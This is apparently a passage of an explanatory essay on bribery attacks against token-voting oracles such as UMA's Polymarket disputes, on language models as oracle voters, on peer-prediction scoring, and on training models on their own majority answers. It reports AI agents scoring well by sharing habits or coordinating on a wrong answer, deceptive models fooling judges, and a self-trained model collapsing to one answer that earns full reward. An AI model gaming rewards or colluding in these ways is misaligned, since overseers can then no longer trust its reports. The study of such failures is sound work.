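Buterin saw several weaknesses from the start. Anyone with more than half the votes can set the result. Someone with 49% can announce a false value, and others may follow for fear of being left out. Participants who profit from a higher price can also report slightly too high while staying in the middle half, and others who expect this will do the same. Rounding the price, or specifying the exchange and the minute, leaves less room for this.

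### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Buterin also considered a voter with 1% of the votes who offers the others a tiny bribe to report a false value. In theory, the bribe makes the false value the better focal point. Buterin thought it absurd to expect this in practice, because each voter would switch only if the others seemed likely to switch too.

A year later Andrew Miller found a bribe that removes this obstacle, which Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, described. P is the normal reward for voting with the majority and epsilon is a small extra amount. The briber promises P plus epsilon to everyone who votes for the wrong answer, but only if that answer loses. Say that the right answer is no, P is $1 and epsilon is 10 cents:

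| | Most others vote no | Most others vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| You vote no | $1 | $0 |
| You vote yes, without the bribe | $0 | $1 |
| You vote yes, with the bribe | $1.10 | $1 |

With the bribe on offer, voting yes pays $1.10 instead of $1 if no wins, and $1 instead of nothing if yes wins. Voting yes is therefore the better choice whatever a voter expects the others to do. If everyone does so, yes wins and the briber owes nothing.

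The promise has to be credible. With 101 voters, the briber's worst outcome is a 51–50 loss, which would cost 50 × $1.10 = $55. The briber therefore needs to show that $55 is available, but spends it only if the attack fails.

One defence against bribery is to let each round of voting decide who earned the rewards in the previous round, so that a briber has to corrupt every later round too. Buterin found two flaws in this defence. A briber who actually pays to corrupt one distant round gives voters in all the earlier rounds a reason to vote the briber's way, and voters care less about distant rewards.

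Paul Sztorc proposed a simpler defence, in which each voter puts down a deposit and more of it is at risk the closer the vote is. If voters on the losing side of a near tie forfeit a $100 deposit, the briber has to promise each of them more than $101 and needs about $5,000 in reserve instead of $55. A successful briber still pays nothing, so the deposits only limit who can attempt the attack.

Voters could also try to take the briber's money. If 51 of them vote no and 50 vote yes, the right answer wins and the briber has to pay the 50. But the 50 earn 10 cents more than the 51, so everyone would rather be among the 50. A no voter loses nothing by switching to yes, and one switch is enough for the briber to win. Buterin thought a more complicated scheme might work one day, but he did not have one.

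The argument assumes that voters care only about money. Buterin noted that Bitcoin's mining rewards have the same flaw and that Bitcoin had survived, perhaps because enough people act honestly that a briber would doubt the attack could succeed. In a follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) argued more broadly that systems that resist small attackers can still be exploited by one large enough to succeed, because a successful attack costs the attacker nothing.

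UMA runs a paid vote used by many blockchain programs. Its *Known Issues* describes a similar bribe against an early version of the system, in which voters hold tokens that become worthless if the vote is corrupted. The system sets aside a reward of *r* for every token and splits the total among the honest voters. If only half the voters are honest, each gets 2*r* per token, so a bribe of slightly more than 2*r* per token is enough to get them to vote dishonestly.

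UMA proposes letting token holders, who don't want their tokens to become worthless, vote to raise the reward above any bribe. This would help against a briber with limited funds. But a small holder's tokens collapse in value just the same however the holder votes, so the threat of a collapse gives them little reason to refuse a bribe. A briber who expects to win and pay nothing can also promise more each time the reward rises.

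### A disputed payout in March 2025

UMA's vote decides payouts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. After an event, anyone can propose the outcome by putting down a bond, and the proposal stands unless someone disputes it. If someone does, UMA's token holders vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. About 1.5% of proposals lead to a dispute, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).

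UMA's *DVM 2.0* describes the rules when the current system launched in 2023. Voters lost 0.1% of their staked tokens for each wrong or missed vote, and the system shared those tokens among the voters who were right. An answer needed the support of 65% of all staked tokens, so a briber had to win more than a bare majority. By December 2024 the penalty had fallen to 0.05%, or 5 tokens for someone with 10,000 staked.

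UMA counts a vote as wrong if it goes against the winning side. It told voters in its guide, "The correct vote is determined by what the consensus of voters chose" (UMA, 2024). Votes stay hidden for the first 24 hours to prevent copying, but UMA also hosts a public discussion of each dispute, which voters can read beforehand to see how others are likely to vote.

In March 2025 Polymarket users could bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. There was no deal, but the market's estimated probability of one rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and the market resolved as yes (Malwa, 2025, *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*). Users had traded about $7 million on the question. Polymarket admitted that the market had resolved too soon, but denied that this was a market failure and refused refunds.

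Many users suspected a single large token holder. cryptonewz (2025) found that one of the five largest voters, an account with about 1.3 million tokens, had voted yes. UMA's supporters replied that nobody had attacked the system and that it had worked as intended.

Both sides could be partly right. The launch rules required at least 5 million tokens to take part, so 1.3 million could not have carried the vote alone. Others must have voted yes too, and nothing published shows why. They may have read the question differently, or they may have expected yes to win and voted with it to avoid the penalty. When voters are paid to agree, the result is the same in both cases. The account risked only 650 tokens, which is 0.05% of its 1.3 million.

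The main complaint in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is that the penalty for a wrong vote does not depend on how much a voter could win by corrupting a particular market. When the true outcome becomes clear, positions on the losing side cost almost nothing, so someone can buy them, swing the vote and collect the full payout. The vote is final, so nobody can overturn it by showing what actually happened.

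Liu and colleagues would keep the vote but let anyone who thinks the result is wrong post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. Voters who backed a wrong result would lose their stake, some of which would compensate the people harmed. In each market, the stake needed to control the vote would have to be at least as large as the possible gain from a wrong result. If someone could gain $1 million from a wrong result and a bare majority decided the vote, voters would have to stake about $2 million in total. In simulations based on past disputes, participation rewards of $120 or less per market attracted enough stake for 99% of the markets that the system accepted, assuming mid-range estimates of voters' workload.

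The trusted reviewer supplies ground truth, and the scheme needs the reviewer only for cases that people appeal. Most disputes are routine. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended with the verdict "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the event had settled it.

A reviewer doesn't help when the question has no clear answer. One Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025, and traders argued over whether a dark jacket with matching-coloured trousers and no tie counted as a suit. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran stalled in June 2026 over the word "permanent". Liu and colleagues accept that punishing a "wrong" vote makes no sense in such cases, and recommend reducing the ambiguity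 before settlement, for example with clearer wording and timely clarifications.

UMA's token holders still settle Polymarket's disputes, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of the site's prices. Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) covers a lawsuit, filed by July 2026, that alleges the process is open to manipulation.

### AI models as voters

Language models could replace the token holders. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. They ran each model three times and took its majority answer to each question. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final ruling on 89.6% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.0%, and one version of GPT-4o on 71.4%.

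These figures measure agreement with the token holders, not accuracy. A model that correctly answered no to a question like the one about the mineral deal would lose a point. The researchers relied on a prompt to keep the models from using information published after the vote, so some of the agreement may come from models using reports of the result.

GenLayer is a blockchain that already uses AI models as voters. Computers called validators run different models. One validator proposes a result, the others work on the same case independently and submit hidden votes, and a majority accepts or rejects the result. GenLayer cites Condorcet's jury theorem to justify this design.

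Anyone who disagrees can appeal by putting down a bond. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators join the original ones and first decide whether the case should be reconsidered. If so, a new leader proposes a result and the whole group votes. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. Appellants earn a reward if they succeed and may lose the bond if they fail.

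The validators have money at stake as well. GenLayer's *Economic Model* sets out rewards for "correctly validating transactions" and penalties for malicious or incompetent work. The last round is binding, so in practice an appeal counts as correct if the last round agrees with it.

Larger panels correct errors due to chance if each validator is usually right. But on a question that misleads most models, adding validators makes the wrong result more likely, so someone appealing a wrong decision is less likely to win with each round. The new validators also start by reading the decision under appeal, which adds to the problem because models often follow an answer they have been shown.

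### Pay for agreement that guessing can't produce

The main reply to these problems is peer prediction, a family of scoring rules that compare agents with each other but are designed to make honest answers pay best. Drazen Prelec published one of the best known, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The score for the answer is

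ln(share who gave the answer / share predicted for it)

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 60% of a large group of agents answer $21 and 40% answer $22, and that all of them predicted 75% and 25%. Those who answered $22 score ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and those who answered $21 score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The minority does better because its answer was more common than predicted, the same comparison that the surprisingly popular rule uses to pick an answer.

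A second score rewards accurate predictions. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and here every agent gets −0.05. If all the agents simply answer $21 and predict that everyone will, both scores are 0, so they earn nothing by agreeing.

This rule rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so they should expect it to turn out more common than the group predicts on average. Prelec proved that honest answers form an equilibrium if the group is large and its members start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. Five billing agents are a small group, and different models may start from different beliefs.

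Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a rule in 2013 that needs no predictions and works for two agents. Both answer many yes-or-no questions. The rule takes one question they both answered and gives a point if their answers match. It then takes one agent's answer to a second question and the other agent's answer to a third, and subtracts a point if those match. The average score is

chance of agreeing on the same question − chance of agreeing on different questions

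Suppose two agents check refunds, half of which are valid, and each agent is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on the same refund in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If each checks a different refund, their verdicts match half the time by chance. The last row of the table is for agents that approve any refund under $20. It assumes that half the refunds are under $20 and that the amount is unrelated to whether a refund is valid.

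| What both agents do | Agree on the same refund | Agree on different refunds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each refund | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always answer yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Check, then report the opposite | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Approve anything under $20 | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If the company rewarded agreement alone, agents that always answered yes would get the highest reward. The subtraction removes that advantage. Two agents that both reported the opposite of their true answers would still be rewarded as much as honest agents, but they are unlikely to settle on this by accident, and a few questions with known answers would expose it.

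The serious problem is in the last row, where agents that share a habit score nearly three times as high as honest ones. They break Dasgupta and Ghosh's assumption that agents' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. Language models can share habits without trying to. In the test with random characters, the same subtraction would give about 0.26 per string to the pairs of models that agreed most, although no string had a right answer. Agents with a common aim could likewise converge on a wrong answer without communicating, and they would score well for it.

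Tests on language models have nevertheless gone fairly well. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2025), Xu, Lu and colleagues scored a model's review of a research paper by how much it helped another model predict a human's review of the same paper. The scores tracked human opinions of review quality about as well as a GPT-4o grader's scores did, and rewording or padding a review inflated them less. Comparing against human reviews matters because people are less likely than another model to share the reviewing model's habits.

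In 2026 Qiu, Carroll and Allen tested peer prediction, which rewards a model more if its answer helps predict other models' answers, on models of up to 405 billion parameters. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the scoring model. Rewards calculated by a model with 135 million parameters also restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion had lost in earlier training. This is good evidence that peer prediction can catch a model that lies while others are honest. But a mistake that all the honest models make would still look informative, because each model's answer would predict the others'.

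When agents are rewarded for agreeing, the best remedy is to check a few answers against ground truth. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown showed in 2016 that when agents can coordinate on easily observed cues, such as the size of a refund, peer prediction always has an equilibrium in which none of them does the work. They compared it with a simpler scheme that pays a fixed amount for most answers and checks a random few against a trusted evaluation. The simpler scheme gave stronger incentives with fewer checks.

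Suppose an agent can review a refund for 10 cents and be right 80% of the time, or guess and be right half the time. The company pays a $5 bonus whenever a spot check confirms the agent's answer. Reviewing a refund raises the chance of a bonus by 30 percentage points if the company spot-checks it, which is worth $1.50, so the company has to spot-check only one refund in 15 to cover the agent's 10 cents. At $2 each, the spot checks cost about 13 cents per refund.

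### Training a model on its own majority

A reward has a more lasting effect when it is used to train the model. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training makes responses that match the label more likely. Because nobody has to supply the right answers, the model can train on the same questions it has to answer.

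Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 in *TTRL*. It more than doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on problems from a 2024 American competition. The trained model also beat a majority vote among the original model's answers, even though majority votes supplied its training labels. This is possible because what a model learns on one problem can help with others, and its majority answers improve as it does.

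To see how the method can go wrong, take a question on which the model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time and various other answers 10% of the time. With enough samples, the wrong answer becomes the label. Say that each round of training multiplies the odds of the labelled answer by 1.5 and leaves the proportions among the others alone:

| Rounds of training | Labelled wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
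|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 5 | 88% | 9% | 2% |
| 10 | 98% | 1% | 0.3% |

Over ten rounds of training, the model's agreement with itself rises from 50% to 98% while its accuracy falls from 40% to 1%, because training leads the model to give whichever answer starts slightly ahead almost every time. If the right answer had started with 50% and the wrong one with 40%, the same training would have made the model right 98% of the time.

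Zuo and colleagues argue that wrong labels do less damage than one might expect, because most samples can still be rewarded correctly. If 10% of the samples give the right answer, 15% give the most common wrong answer, and the other 75% are scattered over different mistakes, then training correctly gives those 75% no reward. That limits the harm, but the only samples rewarded are the 15% that gave the most common wrong answer.

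Longer training exposes a worse problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues found that training on majority answers at first worked about as well as training on correct ones, but performance suddenly collapsed if they continued long enough. The model had learned to give the same final answer to every question, which earns the full reward every time. By matching its own answers, a single model had reached the equilibrium in which everyone answers $31.

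They delayed or avoided the collapse by stopping early, by starting with easier problems, and by taking the labels from a fixed earlier version of the model. Fixed labels remove the incentive to drift towards one universal answer, since the model can no longer change the labels by changing its answers. But fixing the labels doesn't correct those that were wrong to begin with, so for the question with the 50% wrong answer, training would still reinforce that answer.

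Training on majority answers also removes the warning that a split vote gives. Before training, the company could have seen the 50–40 split and known to check the refund by hand. Afterwards, the model is as unanimous about its old mistakes as about everything else, and any agreement threshold the company set earlier is out of date. A company that trains this way should keep some labelled questions out of training, test the model on them every few rounds, and go back to an earlier version if agreement keeps rising while accuracy falls.
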